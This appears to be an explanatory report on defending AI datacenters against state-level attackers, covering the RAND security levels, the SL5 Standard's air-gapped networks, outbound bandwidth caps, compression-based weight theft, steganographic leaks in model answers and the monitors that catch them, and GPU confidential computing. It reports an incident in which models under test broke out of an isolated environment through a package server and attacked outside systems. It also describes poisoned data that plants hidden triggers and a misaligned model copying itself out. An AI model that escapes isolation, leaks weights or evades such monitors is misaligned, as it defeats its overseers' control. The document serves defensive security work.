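# Designing AI datacenters to resist state-level attackers: isolation, hardware protection and the cost of retrofitting

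## What would a state-level attacker want from an AI datacenter, and how is protection against one graded?

An AI datacenter is a building or campus that houses the specialized computers on which developers train and run large AI models. Its most valuable contents are the model weights, which are files of numbers that a model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, which gives governments a reason to spy on these sites. In some circumstances, governments also have reasons to damage them. Since 2024, a small field has grown up around defending a datacenter against an operation that one of the world's most capable states treats as a top priority. People in the field call this degree of protection Security Level 5, or SL5. Much of the debate concerns the datacenter itself as well as its software, because some protections depend on walls, chips and supply contracts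 that a developer has to settle years before a site opens.

### The parts of the site

Training adjusts a model's weights over many passes through a large body of data to improve its output. Inference runs the trained model to produce an answer. Both happen on accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the computation, and a large site holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A host, which is a server with an ordinary processor and operating system, controls each small group of accelerators. It loads programs and data onto the chips and collects the results. The largest models do not fit in the memory of one accelerator, so developers spread each model over many. The interconnect, the set of links between accelerators, carries data among them continuously while they work.

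Storage systems hold the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training so that a crash does not destroy months of work. A separate management network connects to nearly every machine in the building for maintenance. It lets administrators switch machines on and off, read their temperatures and replace their firmware (the low-level software built into a device), even when the host's operating system is not running. The power equipment includes transformers, batteries and backup generators, and the cooling equipment includes pumps, chillers and pipework. Both have their own control computers. Nearly all the electricity that enters the site turns into heat, so a cooling failure stops the accelerators almost as surely as a power failure does.

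### Theft, tampering and sabotage

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's proposal for a US national security program, names three dangers that affect different parts of a datacenter: theft, malicious modification and sabotage.

Stealing a model's weights has the most obvious motive, since the thief can run the model without paying to train it. RAND, an American policy research organization, cited estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training costs have since risen into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A thief who has the weights can also remove the safety training that makes the public version refuse dangerous requests,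 producing an unrestricted copy that no customer can buy.

An attacker could steal a model's weights from several places. They are stored as checkpoints, and to run the model, a host reads them and loads them into accelerator memory. On ordinary hardware they are unencrypted in that memory while the chip computes, and parts of them may also cross the interconnect. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes them harder to move out unnoticed than a document. An attacker may not need to enter the site at all. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes reconstructing it from a large number of its answers.

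Research secrets lack this advantage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the 2024 work from weights to methods, notes that a valuable training technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Such techniques are mostly kept outside the datacenter, in documents, chat messages and people's heads, so the datacenter's own defenses, which can do a great deal to protect weights, can do less to protect research. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. But a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately.

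An attacker can tamper with a model to change what it does. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats the data that enters a site as an asset to protect, because an attacker can plant material in it that gives the trained model a hidden behavior, which stays dormant until triggered. Altering a stored checkpoint, the training software on the hosts or the accelerators' firmware could have the same result. Nothing goes missing, so the owner has no obvious loss to investigate. The danger grows with the owner's trust in the model. If a developer uses it to write security software or conduct research, a hidden fault can pass into everything the model helps to build.

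Power, cooling and the management network are the natural targets for sabotage, because a single fault in any of them can stop thousands of accelerators. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the group that later wrote the SL5 Standard, argued that the motive for sabotage would outlast the motive to steal. A rival that has caught up has little reason to take the other side's weights, but more reason to delay its work, especially once AI systems do much of the research on their successors and a short lead might become permanent. She said nobody knows how long an interruption would have to last before the victim could no longer recover. Her argument depends on this runaway acceleration, which is a forecast. She also observed that, even without such acceleration, sabotage can be slow and covert, gradually reducing performance and wasting money and computing time before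 anyone identifies a cause.

### RAND's five levels

The terms for grading protection come from the 2024 RAND report, which dealt only with the theft of weights. RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and specialists in insider threats. With their help, it listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. The methods include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribery, tampering with equipment, reading side channels (information that leaks through physical effects such as radio emission or power use), armed break-in and military takeover. Most have a documented precedent. Where RAND found no public precedent, it relied on experts who judged the method likely or testified that states had used it.

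They then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
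| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people in varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

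An operation of the fifth class has a hundred times as much money behind it as one of the fourth. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred fourth-class operations a year, while the fifth class covers only the handful they care about most. A system at SL1 to SL4 is defined as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but the definition of SL5 is a good deal weaker, requiring only that the system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

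To decide what each level requires, experts scored each of 38 attack vectors from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. Each protective measure then went into the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it counters. Eight of the vectors scored as infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defense against them. The scores are rounded expert opinions. They also assume a victim with no more than basic security, so they indicate which methods an attacker has available, not whether those methods would defeat a well-defended site.

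The levels are cumulative. At SL5, RAND adds requirements to keep weights on a completely isolated network except where they are in production use, to verify key hardware with formal mathematical methods, and to counter side channels with measures such as injected noise and deliberate delays. Nobody enters the protected area unsupervised. Hardware and software come only from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source, and lost encryption keys cannot be recovered, because an attacker could also exploit a recovery system. Protection has to match what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. RAND also asks for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3, on the assumption that an attacker at this level will get through several. When security and availability conflict, security takes priority, even if that leaves a fault in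 a working system undiagnosed.

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Some of the necessary products did not exist, and RAND expected developers to need help from the national security community.

The experts agreed closely about the lowest security levels but hardly at all about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an operation of the fifth class. They also disagreed about the measures that would reduce productivity most, including how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. The SL5 list is therefore best read as an informed starting point. RAND itself offered its benchmarks for calibration and said they were not meant to be a complete standard.

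### The SL5 Standard and its attacker

The SL5 Task Force set out to write one. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the project as a collaboration of AI developers, datacenter operators, chip suppliers and security specialists.

Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, lead the group, which began work in March 2025. They and four colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard as a preliminary draft in March 2026. Contributors named in the acknowledgments include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they do not necessarily endorse the contents.

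The document is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. An overlay adds instructions to particular controls without changing the catalogue's text. Version 0.1 covers only measures with long lead times, such as construction and chip design, which Thiergart and colleagues say developers cannot add on short notice. Carrying out all of it would not be enough to reach SL5, which requires many other controls. Later revisions are to draw those controls from existing US government baselines.

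Its threat model takes over RAND's fifth class almost word for word: about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, years of work, and budgets up to $1 billion, backed by infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades. The infrastructure and access may matter more than the money. They include legal cover and the interception of communications networks, and RAND warns against estimating an attack's cost as if the attacker started from nothing. A state that already holds a stock of undisclosed software flaws can reuse one at little extra cost. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes such an organization's staff as a mix of hackers, surveillance and logistics specialists, saboteurs, and human intelligence agents, able to attack a target in several ways at once.

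The standard's scope is much broader than RAND's. It aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of models, research, inputs and outputs, so it covers tampering and sabotage as well as theft. Its main case is a developer that is close to fully automating its own AI research and for which internal use of a model is worth more than sales to customers. This helps explain why the standard can propose a network with no outside connection. It also lists a misaligned AI model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out, as an insider threat, though this revision contains no measures specific to that threat.

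### Where developers stand

Developers say fairly little in public about how well they protect their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the published policies of twelve companies and finds that weight security is a common component, but these policies are commitments and don't measure how secure the weights are. Anthropic has been more specific than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its list of the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard should stop: criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". The list doesn't include state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. The company wrote that it expected to need a higher standard that would protect against theft by state-level adversaries.

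More recent company documents report some progress. According to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes an SL4 control that lets only approved programs run, and limits on how fast data can leave its network. SL4 calls for such limits in hardware, but Anthropic enforces them at the network level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for models that reach its "Critical" capability threshold, but gives few details about that security. Neither company claims in these documents to have reached SL5.

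Outside judgements are consistent with this. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. She called this her own estimate, and she leads an organization that aims to close the gap. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put leading developers at roughly SL3. It also lists lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, including one in which an unauthorized group reached the company's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Gaining access that way doesn't require a billion-dollar adversary, which suggests that a company can have SL4 measures in some places and ordinary weaknesses in others. Developers are probably near SL3, though the evidence is thin, and nobody has made a credible public case that any of them has reached SL5.

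Sources differ somewhat on how far protection must depart from established security practice. Chris Meserole (2026) argued in *The AI Security Landscape* that new AI capabilities do not demand new kinds of security practice, and that companies should strengthen and adapt established ones. He was testifying to a committee of the US Congress on behalf of an industry body with six large developers as members. RAND argued in 2024 that standard industry principles and off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. They could both be right if Meserole was referring to typical attackers. He did not say what level of security the body's members had reached.

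The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing cases at Meta and Mistral. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a leak can happen without a break-in. A lack of publicly known thefts is still weak evidence of safety, because several of RAND's interviewees said that the great majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public.

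No public test shows that any site meets SL5, and it is hard to see how a private company would arrange one. It can hire skilled people to attack its systems, but not a thousand of them for several years, backed by a state's network of informants and intercepted cables. The threat model also assumes a fixed number of experts, while attackers' methods are changing. Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea already use AI agents at many stages of an attack, so far fewer than 1,000 experts may soon be able to do the same work. Most of RAND's analysis also leaves out a developer's own government, which can send officers into the site with legal authority. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company, without a government's powers of investigation, can vet its staff well enough to avoid hiring someone working for such an attacker.

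## What does air-gapping an AI datacenter involve, and how well does it keep a model in?

RAND's SL5 list calls for isolating the weights except in production use, and the SL5 Standard calls for isolating the research around them as well. An air gap, the strictest form of isolation, means that the protected system has no network connection to outside networks. People also use the term loosely for weaker arrangements, each of which leaves a route that an attacker can probe from another country.

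### Four kinds of isolation

With filtered internet access, machines can connect to outside servers, but their traffic passes through a firewall or a proxy (a server that fetches things on behalf of other machines). This filter permits some connections and blocks the rest. Most company networks work this way. The filter has to communicate with both the internal network and the internet, so an attacker who finds a flaw in its software can use it to cross from one to the other.

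Machines on a private network have addresses that the internet cannot reach and usually no direct route out. They often still share systems with the outside, such as a server that downloads software packages, a login system or a gateway for staff who work from home. Anyone who takes over one of these systems gains its connections. Many private networks are therefore filtered internet connections that run through an intermediate machine.

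A data diode is a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. In the common optical design, a transmitter on one side sends light down a fiber to a receiver on the other. The receiving side has no light source for sending data back, so no software error can reverse the flow. Because ordinary internet protocols wait for the receiver to acknowledge each batch of data, computers on the sending side have to simulate those acknowledgements. The sender also repeats data or adds redundancy in case some of it is lost.

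A diode's direction determines what it protects. A diode that only lets data into a datacenter can deliver training data without giving the weights a way out, but it doesn't keep out poisoned data. If the diode only lets data out, it can send temperature readings to a remote control room without letting commands in, but the weights could leave through it too. The NIST catalogue that Thiergart and colleagues built on mentions one-way hardware as one means of controlling information, but version 0.1 of their standard does not require a diode at any particular point.

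An air-gapped system has no outside connection, so data enters and leaves only when somebody carries it, usually on a drive or tape. A remote attacker therefore needs someone to carry data across the gap, willingly or not. The operator still has to bring in software, data and spare parts, but these arrive in occasional deliveries that people can inspect, instead of a continuous stream of traffic.

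### The two networks of the SL5 Standard

The standard places one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, supports model development, training and internal use, and has no connection to external networks. It can span several sites, including offices far from the datacenter. All its equipment and access points must be inside physically hardened areas called Red Zones.

The weight enclaves sit inside the outer network. They hold the weights and the machines that use them directly for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings). Only software that the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed may run there. Researchers cannot open an interactive coding session in an enclave, so they lose one of the usual ways of working with a model. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network link may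 join two enclaves directly.

The outer network has looser rules because researchers need room to experiment. The main case the standard covers is a model that writes and runs its own experiments, using code that has not passed full human review. This code runs on confined machines with few privileges, outside the enclaves, so a mistake or hidden attack in it has no direct access to the weights.

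Thiergart and colleagues describe the enclaves as "air-gapped subnetworks", which is a loose use of the term. The outer network is truly air-gapped, but each enclave is connected to it through a controlled boundary that lets code and questions in and answers out.

At each end of a link between sites, the standard requires at least two inline encryptors, which are devices that encrypt everything passing through them. They must be made by different companies and connected in series, so that the second encrypts outgoing traffic again. An attacker who taps the cable and knows a secret flaw in one company's product must still break the other's encryption. The requirement follows the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". Both devices must meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, and the draft suggests that the NSA's own certified devices might be preferable if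 the government makes them available.

Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must also travel through hardened, alarmed conduit. US rules for secret facilities normally require this only for unencrypted traffic.

Even so, the cable between two cities runs through territory that the developer does not control, so the separation there depends on encryption rather than on the absence of a path. The draft leaves open whether several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against a state, and how to provide backups for encryptors that cut the link when they fail. How far training can spread across sites depends on the answers.

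### One dataset in, one answer out

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a new collection of scientific papers from the web. An internet-connected machine outside the SL5 Network downloads them, and they go to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors then search the papers for adversarial content, including text that would give the trained model a hidden behavior, instructions that would hijack a model reading them, and malicious patterns in code. The same screening applies to images, audio, video and configuration files, because a model might process any of them.

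If the detectors find nothing, the papers may move into the outer network. Any file that the detectors flag or cannot process goes into quarantine until a human reviewer clears or rejects it. The developer may send reviewers every quarantined file or only a sample, depending on the number of false alarms and available reviewers. Staff keep examples of what the detectors caught and record which detector version screened each item, so that they can rescan old data when the detectors improve. Cleared papers finally enter the enclave, where signed training code reads them.

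Version 0.1 does not specify how the papers physically get from staging to the inside. Under a strict reading of its ban on external connections, staff would have to carry them across on drives. An inward-pointing diode would be faster, but it is still a kind of connection.

Detecting tampered data is the weak point. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and they ask developers to invest in research without assuming that it will succeed. Staging gives a developer time to inspect a delivery, a record of it and a place to stop it, but cannot guarantee that it is clean. The air gap therefore protects much less against tampering through data than against a remote break-in.

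A researcher in a San Francisco office types a question for the model. The office is a Red Zone on the outer network, so the question passes through two encryptors, a protected link and two more encryptors at the datacenter before it enters the enclave. The model may write thousands of words of intermediate reasoning before it answers. Software inside the enclave can discard this reasoning and send only the answer back to the office through the outbound limit.

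The answer has left the enclave but is still inside the air gap. Under the standard, the researcher has no network route for giving it to a customer or posting it online.

### How a slow link protects a large file

Any link that carries answers out of an enclave can also carry weights, so the standard requires hardware that caps the total number of bytes that can leave per second. The cap holds even if an attacker defeats the access controls and the monitoring misses it. Because the weights are so large, the cap makes them slow to copy out.

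The calculation is a division:

T = S / B

Here S is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the outbound rate in bytes per second, and T is the time in seconds a thief needs to move them all out. A model with one trillion parameters stored at 2 bytes each has S = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). An ordinary datacenter link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so a thief could move the weights out in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) the theft takes 23 days, and at 100 kilobytes per second (kB/s) it takes 231 days.

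A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Developers often run models at half or a quarter of their original size, and a fourfold reduction cuts 231 days to 58. A thief can compress the weights further than a developer would, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run efficiently as long as it can be repaired later.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested compression on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They grouped its weights, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a small codebook, and repeated the process on the remaining error, which left 1.15 bits per parameter. They then rebuilt the model and trained it further on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of its original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6 percent.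 Random weights given the same extra training scored no better than chance, so the recovered ability came from the compressed file.

The paper describes this as sixteenfold compression, although a reduction from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. Its results suggest that larger models compress better, perhaps 160-fold for a model with 70 billion parameters. That estimate is based on how closely the rebuilt weights match the originals, which is weaker evidence than a working model would be. The tested models are also far smaller than today's leading ones. Still, a developer that sets its cap assuming fourfold compression is taking a risk.

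| Outbound rate | 2 TB uncompressed | Compressed 4× | Compressed 16× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 4 MB/s | 5.8 days | 35 hours | 9 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 5.8 days | 35 hours |
| 100 kB/s | 231 days | 58 days | 14 days |

How long a theft must take for the defender to be safe depends on how likely the defender is to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability p of detection on each day, so that a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p were 1 percent, a thief who needed 231 days would succeed about 10 percent of the time. If compression cut the theft to 58 days, the figure would rise to 56 percent, and at 14 days it would reach 86 percent. The 1 percent is illustrative, since nobody has published a measured value, and a fixed daily probability ignores the attacker's ability to avoid attention.

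Serving the public makes it harder to keep the cap low. A popular service might produce a million tokens a second, which is 4 MB/s at about 4 bytes of text per token. If a thief could use all of that bandwidth, the uncompressed weights would be out in under six days. Images, voice and video need far more bandwidth than text and would give a thief more traffic in which to hide the weights.

A cap on output delays theft much longer when only a small internal staff uses the model. Suppose 1,000 researchers each read ten pages of output a day, which Brown and colleagues assume is average for a user of a text service. They would need around 30 megabytes a day in total. Under a cap set at that level, a thief would need more than 180 years to extract the model, or 11 years with sixteenfold compression. The standard's main case, a model that automates research, falls between these extremes because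 it sends out code and experiments at machine speed. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving data-intensive systems into the enclave, combining results before they leave, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. They set no numerical threshold, and they acknowledge that the method fails if the necessary outputs are not much smaller than the model.

A cap also has to cover every route out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, lists three kinds: the main network, the management network and covert channels. Limiting each server separately would not be enough. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. The building itself needs protection against leaks by radio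 or power line. The standard makes another exception for transfers between enclaves that exceed the cap, which must use encrypted physical media. A two-terabyte drive can fit in a pocket, so these transfers rely on guards and encryption keys for protection instead of a slow link.

### Anthropic's outbound limits

Anthropic has put a version of this idea into practice. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the company's model weights. Anthropic says its security systems can block traffic when an unusual flow suggests a theft. The company called most of its other new measures established practice but singled this one out as experimental.

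The company did not publish its rate limits, and its wording suggests that in May 2025 they were still too high to fully protect the model. It expected to lower them enough to make theft before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much else. It reported that the work had already improved its ability to detect intrusions, because its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why before they could limit it.

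### Finding weights hidden in ordinary answers

A developer that serves the public cannot cut its outbound traffic to almost nothing, so researchers have looked for ways to make the traffic less useful to a thief. An attacker who controls an inference server can hide data in the choice of words. Where two words would fit equally well, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1, and the answer still reads normally. An outside accomplice with an ordinary account collects the answers and decodes them.

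Rinberg and colleagues' design relies on a developer being able to replay its model's choices. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then uses random numbers to pick one. Those numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. With the same model, question and seed, a second machine should pick the same tokens. In the design, a gateway logs every question, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server replays a random sample using a trusted copy of the model. Because this server already has the complete answer, it can check all the tokens in one parallel pass, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating the answer.

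Honest replays do not match perfectly. Accelerators add long lists of numbers in an order that varies with the workload, so rounding produces tiny differences. These can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied, which the researchers found at about 2 percent of positions. They therefore score each token by how plausibly rounding could have produced it under the recorded seed. They count a token as dangerous if it scores badly and also ranks low in the model's probabilities.

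They tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On the largest model, a thief who wanted to stay unnoticed could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. At the service with a million tokens a second, the theft would take about three years instead of six days, or 72 days if the thief also compressed the data sixteenfold.

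The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as 0.01, but its main text gives 0.01 percent, a hundred times lower. A service that produced a million tokens a second and checked them all would raise 10,000 false flags a second at the first rate and 100 at the second. The design assumes an uncompromised verification server, logs that nobody can alter, a secret choice of which answers to check, and no side channels. A state-level attacker would target these assumptions. The researchers present the scheme mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4 and as a basis for SL5.

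They left it to each developer to decide how to combine weak evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a way to do this. Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a kind that rounding seldom causes, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ is the size of a bet that the monitor sets using only earlier answers. On honest traffic A averages no more than q, so E averages no more than 1 and the score does not tend to grow. By a theorem from probability theory, the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in estimating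 q brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1 percent. The full version averages seven such scores, each for a different degree of mismatch.

The researchers tested the monitor with four open models and two attackers. The weaker attacker cannot see the seed, so some of its substitutions fall where rounding is unlikely to explain them. The monitor caught it every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues' classifier, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, never detected this attacker and raised an alarm on every stream of honest traffic. The researchers chose that setting themselves because Rinberg and colleagues had not prescribed one.

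The stronger attacker knows the seed and substitutes a different token only when two tokens are nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught it after a median of 85 answers when it leaked about 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor failed to catch it within the 250 answers of each trial at any rate tested, up to 0.03 bits per token. At that rate and a million tokens a second, leaking 2 TB would take about 17 years, or about one year with sixteenfold compression. The trials were short, since a busy service produces 250 answers in a moment. A longer trial might have caught the attacker, or might have shown that its substitutions were indistinguishable from rounding. The guarantee also holds only while the questions and software resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker with its own accounts can choose the questions.

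These are useful delays against bulk theft of weights. As Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge, they offer little protection for small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or fewer than twenty long answers.

### Attacks across air gaps and through filters

Air gaps have failed before, usually because something has to cross them. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware identified in 2010 that targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the control systems had no internet connection. It spread on removable drives, and researchers traced its earliest known infections to a few Iranian companies, some of which supplied industrial control equipment. Once inside the plant, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists have reported that a recruited insider helped bring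 it in, though no government has confirmed this.

Stuxnet is strong evidence that a state can get an attack into an isolated site through removable media, suppliers and possibly staff. It is weaker evidence that a state could steal a model from one, because the attackers only had to get in a small program that could then work without further instructions. A thief would have to get terabytes out, or at best some tens or hundreds of gigabytes. An air gap combined with a low cap on outbound data therefore protects better against theft than against sabotage. The air gap also denies intruders a live connection, so they have to plan the attack in advance or work through someone on site.

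A more recent case involved one of the weaker kinds of isolation. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an internal environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the environment gave the models no direct internet access but let them reach Artifactory, a product that fetches and stores software packages for other machines to install. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models first used Artifactory as an improvised message board and later exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet.

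From there, the models used an unsecured access point belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base for attacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards, and confirms that the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report describes the controls they circumvented as "intended to isolate them from the internet". The company conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

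The agents got out through the one filtered exception to this private network. In the SL5 design, staff would bring software packages in through staging, so a package server with the same flaw would have given the agents no route to the internet. They could still have exchanged messages on it and attacked other machines on the same network. This is a single incident, and the attackers started inside the system, unlike most human intruders. But they needed neither a state's budget nor an accomplice, and a foreign intelligence service could exploit a flaw in a filter just as well if it found the flaw before the defenders did.

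### Can researchers work behind an air gap?

The main argument against an air gap is that people have to get work done behind it. Ziyad Edher, who works on infrastructure and security at Anthropic, gave a 2026 talk at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, titled *So you think you can airgap? (No.)*. A machine-written summary on a conference website says he considers a true air gap impractical for remote research. He proposed instead to rely on the difference in scale between weights, measured in terabytes, and legitimate traffic, measured in megabytes per second, even where a developer cannot trust its own computing nodes.

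The objection has some merit. Researchers install new software, read new papers and share code with colleagues all day, and on a network with no outside connection, all of this has to be delivered through staging. A developer that adopts an air gap may fall behind if its competitors don't. Edher is also describing a system his company operates, whereas no leading developer has publicly reported running its research on the standard's design.

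Thiergart and colleagues address the distance between researchers and the datacenter by extending the protected network to the researchers' offices. An office in San Francisco can belong to the SL5 Network if it meets the same physical rules as the datacenter and connects through the paired encryptors. Staff there can use the models and run experiments without traveling to the datacenter, but not from home or on a laptop that also has an internet connection.

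Both designs depend on a cap on outbound data. On a connected research network, an attacker who breaks in can send instructions, watch the response and collect whatever gets through the cap. An air gap removes that live control. It also closes the easiest way out for research methods and small secrets, which no bandwidth cap can protect. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to move weights and other key assets onto air-gapped networks, and it described its outbound limits as a step in that direction. A well-enforced cap on a connected network may be a reasonable level of protection against attackers below the fifth class. The case for a full air gap is stronger against a top-priority state operation, provided the developer can accept doing research without live internet access.

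## What must the chips and servers protect by themselves?

An air gap and a cap on outbound data control what crosses the edge of an enclave. They do much less to stop an attacker who is already inside, perhaps through a bribed administrator or a flaw in an approved program. On an ordinary server, that attacker only has to take over the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an NVIDIA GPU runs in its normal mode, the host's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's memory.

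Encryption protects the weights in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to compute with them. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, finds it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere in the building. Confidential computing confines the readable weights to a hardware-protected area that the host's owner and software cannot read.

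RAND strongly recommended confidential computing for SL4 and SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND required that the protected area resist physical attack, that the key to the weights be created and kept inside it, and that it run only code specified, audited and signed in advance. They add that a developer might keep a dangerous model in such areas from the start of training, so that even the developer's own staff never have direct access to the weights.

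### The path of the weights

Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of the process for loading an encrypted checkpoint onto an NVIDIA H100 that is just starting up. The H100 belongs to the first generation of commercial GPUs with confidential computing. NVIDIA publishes few details, so the researchers intercepted messages between the chip and its driver (the software that controls the GPU) and compared them with the company's patents.

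The accelerator must first start in a known state. Its root of trust, a protected part of the chip that holds its identity keys, checks the first code the chip runs. On the H100, permanent code in the silicon checks the signature on the firmware of a small security processor. That processor then checks the next processor's firmware before letting it start. The chip rejects firmware without a valid NVIDIA signature, even from someone who fully controls the host. The other protections depend on this step, because an attacker who could replace the firmware could turn them off.

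Attestation also gives the developer evidence that the chip started correctly. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU. At startup, the GPU derives a second key from this secret and from short cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware, called measurements. It uses the second key to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. The developer's verification software follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA to confirm that the GPU is genuine, then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

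In the process that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier gets the approved values from one NVIDIA online service and uses another to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. An air-gapped site cannot reach either service. It would have to bring in copies of their data through staging, so it would detect a revoked certificate later than a connected site.

Once the accelerator passes, a key service releases the key that decrypts the checkpoint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for this step. With a single protected area, only the accelerator can use the key, and the host forwards encrypted data that it cannot read. With two protected areas, the one on the host's processor receives the key, decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator.

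NVIDIA's current products use two areas. The one on the host is a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the host. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* confirms that model decryption keys go to this virtual machine after attestation.

The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 session keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Neither side can read the other's protected memory directly, so the driver encrypts a block of weights and puts it in a shared buffer, where anyone on the host can see only the encrypted version. The GPU copies the block into its protected memory and decrypts it there. An authentication tag exposes any change to the block, and a counter on each side makes a message fail if an attacker resends it.

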